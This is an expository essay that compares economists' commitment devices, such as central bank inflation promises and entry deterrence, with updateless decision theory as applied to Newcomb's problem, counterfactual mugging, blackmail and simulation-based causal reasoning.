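In the inflation model, people expect inflation of 2 because they work out what a bank with those goals will do. If one bank privately resolves to deliver zero, they will still expect 2, and the bank's loss will be 16. A predictor who had studied that bank might have noticed its resolve and expected zero, in which case the loss would be 4. Real forecasters consider both the bank's incentives and its officials' speeches. The more their forecasts depend on what the individual bank has resolved to do, the more its decision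 resembles Newcomb's problem.

The economist Robert Sugden raised a related difficulty in 1991. He noted that a player cannot treat other players' actions as lotteries with fixed probabilities, because those actions depend on how the other players reason about her. An accuracy of 75 percent must therefore be derived from the analysis of a game rather than assumed.

One can build such a game by making the predictor a player who wants to be right. Suppose the woman thinks there is a probability p that the predictor can see her choice and then change what is in the opaque box. Taking only that box gains her an average of $1,000,000p and costs her $1,000, so she does it if p is at least 1 in 1,000. The predictor knows p, so it predicts her choice correctly in every case. But under ordinary game theory, she takes one box only because her choice might cause the million to appear. If p is zero,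 she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Workers who cannot reopen their wage contracts after seeing the bank's policy are like a predictor with p equal to zero.

*The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games* uses games in which payoffs can depend on beliefs as well as actions. It compares Newcomb's problem to the familiar case of a player who ends up worse off because she gains an attractive option. If the player in Newcomb's problem were unable to take the transparent box, the predictor would expect her to take only the other one, and she would get the million. A central bank that cannot create surprise inflation benefits in the same way.

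### Wei Dai's proposal and counterfactual mugging

Wei Dai proposed updateless choice in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong. Dai asked readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI that knows its own source code, receives a string of data and has to choose an output. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the post did not yet use the word "updateless".

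McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the later version formally. Before looking at its data, the algorithm considers every function f that assigns an output to each possible input, and calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is a possible course of events, M(f, E) is its prior probability if the algorithm implements f, and U(E) is its utility. The algorithm picks the function with the highest total and then returns the output that function assigns to the input it receives.

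Dai's first version chose the output for each input separately, which could fail in the same way as Selten's agents. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20, but gets nothing unless it would have asked for the same amount after the other result. If it chooses separately for each result, it may settle on $10 for both, because switching to $20 after only one result would earn nothing. An agent that chooses a complete plan asks for $20 after either result.

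The standard test case came a few months before Dai's post, from Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks a man for $100. On heads, it gives him $10,000 if it predicts that he would have paid on tails. Judged in advance, being someone who pays is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950

When the predictor asks for the money, the man knows that the coin has landed tails. Causal and evidential agents both refuse, because paying can no longer bring them anything. An updateless agent pays because, according to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, his decision affects both the heads case and the tails case, and he keeps giving them equal weight after he learns which one he is in.

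The man resembles the lucky person who refused to share a prize of 100 after the draw, except that the predictor bases its payment on what the man would do. The two people who might have won that prize could also insure each other without a contract if each could reliably predict the other and the winner shared only if the other would have done the same.

### How the two kinds of commitment differ

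| | Commitment in economics | Updateless choice |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a person comply | A contract, law, sunk cost or delegate | Her own way of deciding |
| What others have to know | That she has bound herself | What she would choose |
| Planning stage | Usually a real date | Possibly one she never lived through |
| Prior | Beliefs that people held at that date | The agent's own prior, whether or not she ever considered the case |
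| If others do the same | The first to commit usually gains | Nobody is clearly first |

Schelling's house buyer keeps to his price because he would otherwise lose his bet. Nesov described a similar device for his own problem, in which the man could sign a contract with a third party to lose $1,000 if he refused to give the predictor $100. An updateless agent pays without having to arrange a contract, but outsiders then have nothing to inspect.

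Other people therefore have to learn how she decides. Suppose an updateless incumbent faces a possible entrant, with Selten's payoffs, and the entrant recognises it as updateless with probability r. An entrant who doesn't recognise it assumes that it will share the market, and enters. A policy of fighting earns the incumbent 5r on average and a policy of sharing earns 2, so it should plan to fight only if r is above 2/5. An updateless agent whom nobody can read has no reason to adopt threats that would be harmful to itself to carry out. In the mugging, paying can be the better policy even if the predictor can barely read the agent, because the stakes are so unequal. The predictor only has to be right more than 50.5 percent of the time, assuming it is equally accurate about people who pay and people who refuse.

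Governments and firms can usually commit before the people they want to influence form their expectations. The man in Nesov's thought experiment cannot commit in advance because he learns of the game only after the coin has landed. The closest parallel in economics is the timeless perspective, under which a central bank acts as if it had made an earlier promise. But the bank may benefit from this when later shocks arrive, whereas the man will never meet the predictor again.

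Without a real planning stage, it is also harder to say which prior counts. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the two probabilities of ½ in the calculation come from. They come from the predictor's statement that the coin was fair, so they describe what someone would believe after hearing the rules but before hearing the result. An agent that judged its policy from an earlier position might get another answer. Suppose it thought then that it was equally likely to meet this predictor or a different one that pays $10,000 on heads only to people who would refuse the first. Paying would be worth ½ × 4,950 = 2,475 and refusing ½ × 5,000 = 2,500, so an updateless agent would refuse. Gul's doubts about priors for a stage that never took place also apply here, although the agent needs only its own prior, not one shared with others.

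Both approaches have a problem when several committed parties conflict. In the duopoly, a firm that commits to an output of 5 earns 12.5 if its rival adapts. If both firms commit to 5, the price falls to cost and both earn nothing. Economists ask which firm could commit first, but two updateless firms may never have committed at any particular time. Blackmail raises the same difficulty. *Arbital's Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes an enemy who sets up a machine that will publish a secret, hurting both sides, unless the victim pays. Under standard game theory, the victim should pay. An updateless victim may refuse because blackmailers avoid people who are known to refuse, but an updateless blackmailer may target them anyway because most victims give in. What each does depends on their priors about the other, and choosing the best policy ex ante doesn't determine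 which of them should yield.

### When the predictor gathered its evidence

The plan that is best ex ante in a causal sense can differ from the one that is best in an evidential sense. Suppose the predictor in the mugging examines the man before it tosses the coin, and he doesn't consider that he might be inside the predictor's simulation. In that case, whether he accepts an offer to commit depends on when the offer comes.

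| When he gets the offer | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor examines him | Commits to paying | Commits to paying |
| After the examination, before he learns the result | Refuses | Commits to paying |
| After he learns that the coin landed tails | Refuses | Refuses |

A causal agent wants to commit before the examination, because committing then would change what the predictor finds. After the examination, committing can no longer affect the prediction, but an evidential agent still treats his commitment as a sign of what the predictor found, until he knows that the coin landed tails.

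*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an extreme version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on the chooser's DNA at birth. Throughout her life, a causal agent would then plan to take both boxes, because a commitment to one box could help her only if she made it before she was born.

Economists seldom need this distinction because they assume the planner chooses a plan before anyone reacts to it. A central bank that promises zero inflation before people sign wage contracts can causally influence those contracts. If people instead forecast inflation only from the governor's childhood and ignored the promise, making it binding would not help the bank, and only an evidential planner would see a reason to make it.

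### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have their own model of a choice that depends on how another player decides. In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A prisoner's dilemma, for example, might give each player 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In an ordinary one-shot game, defecting is better whatever the other player does.

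Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Each gets 3. If one player submitted anything else, the other program would defect and that player would get at most 2, so the two programs form a Nash equilibrium. This doesn't require evidential reasoning, because each player's program causes the other program to act as it does. But the equilibrium is fragile, because adding a blank space to one program would end the cooperation. Two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium.

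In economic terms, the model gives the players a commitment device, because they cannot rewrite their programs after submitting them. If each could read the other's program and then replace their own, both would want to switch to defecting, and neither would trust the other's first version. The model therefore supports updateless verdicts only for agents who have such a device.

### Could the chooser be a simulation?

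A causal agent can also reach the updateless verdict if she thinks she may be part of the prediction. Cooper and colleagues suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with probability one half. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. The predictor is therefore right 75 percent of the time.

The woman cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. If she counts decisions in the way that gives 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem, she thinks she is the simulation with probability 1/3. Taking one box then gains $1 million if she is simulated and loses $1,000 if she is real, so on average it gains

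⅓ × 1,000,000 − ⅔ × 1,000 ≈ 332,667

This assumes that a simulated woman cares about how much money the real one gets. The result equals the ex ante advantage of taking one box, $499,000, divided by the 1.5 decisions she expects to make. The absent-minded driver's calculation had the same form.

Cooper and colleagues then asked whether this works when nobody is literally simulating anybody. In their example, a woman plays the prisoner's dilemma above with her twin. The twin decides twice, forgetting the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. The woman believes that if she cooperates with probability p, her twin will cooperate each time with probability

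1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

The twin would behave exactly this way if she simulated the woman three times before each decision, did what most of the simulations did five times in six, and otherwise did the opposite. There would then be six simulated women and one real one. If the woman gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real, causal reasoning supports three plans.

| Probability that she cooperates | Her ex ante payoff |
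|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

They include both the best possible plan and the worst. At 0.36 she is indifferent between her two actions, so she has no reason to change either one on its own, even though almost any other plan would be better.

Cooper and colleagues proved that suitable beliefs of this kind always make the best ex ante plan acceptable to a causal agent if others' behaviour is a differentiable function of her probabilities of choosing each action and she randomizes independently at each decision. These beliefs may be strange, since she may have to think that she could be her twin, or that her action in the twin's place would be altered. Cooper and colleagues also proved that the approach can fail when others' behaviour changes abruptly with her policy. It can fail in this way under any theory that gives her some chance of being each exact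 copy of herself that might exist and no chance of being in a situation that cannot arise.

A version of Newcomb's problem with two predictors shows how this can happen. Each predictor checks whether the woman is certain to take one box, and the opaque box is filled if at least one finds that she is. A woman who is certain to take one box gets $1 million, and any other policy earns at most $1,000. But suppose she is following the best policy and considers departing from it. If she is inside one predictor's simulation, a different choice would change nothing, because the other predictor would still find her certain to take one box. If she is real, taking both boxes gains her $1,000. Taking both is therefore the better choice under causal reasoning, however small her chance of being real.

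### Why comply without a device?

In standard economic theory, the answer to Newcomb's problem depends on when the player chooses. Before the predictor examines her, she should commit to taking one box if she can, but once the boxes are in front of her, she should take both if she is still free to choose. The theory treats a central bank's promise of low inflation the same way. On this view, a person who pays the predictor $100 in counterfactual mugging makes a mistake, because nothing binds him to the plan and he knows he has already missed the prize.

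Supporters of updateless choice reply that people who reason this way never get the prize, because the predictor foresees that they will refuse to pay. They can strengthen the point by making the game symmetric. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, and then pays $10,000 if the person would have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 for certain, and someone who always refuses gets nothing.

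This is a good argument for becoming a person who pays, or for building a machine that does, and an economist can accept it. Building such a machine is an ordinary commitment, like appointing Rogoff's central banker. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* partly supports this view. It keeps the updateless recommendations but suggests basing them on something like cooperation with one's past self, which lies outside decision theory.

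People often face choices they made no plan for. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Can you control the past?*, one commenter agreed that it can be hard to work out what one "should have" committed to, and suggested setting aside time now to think through hypothetical cases. Someone who does this and keeps her resolutions is a resolute chooser in McClennen's sense.

Nesov's man had no chance to make a resolution. An updateless agent would say that this doesn't matter, because the predictor responds to what he would do, not to what he resolved earlier. This explains why people who pay do better on average. But once he learns that the coin landed tails, it gives him a reason to hand over the $100 only if he still cares about how his policy does on average, and not just about the money he can still gain or lose.
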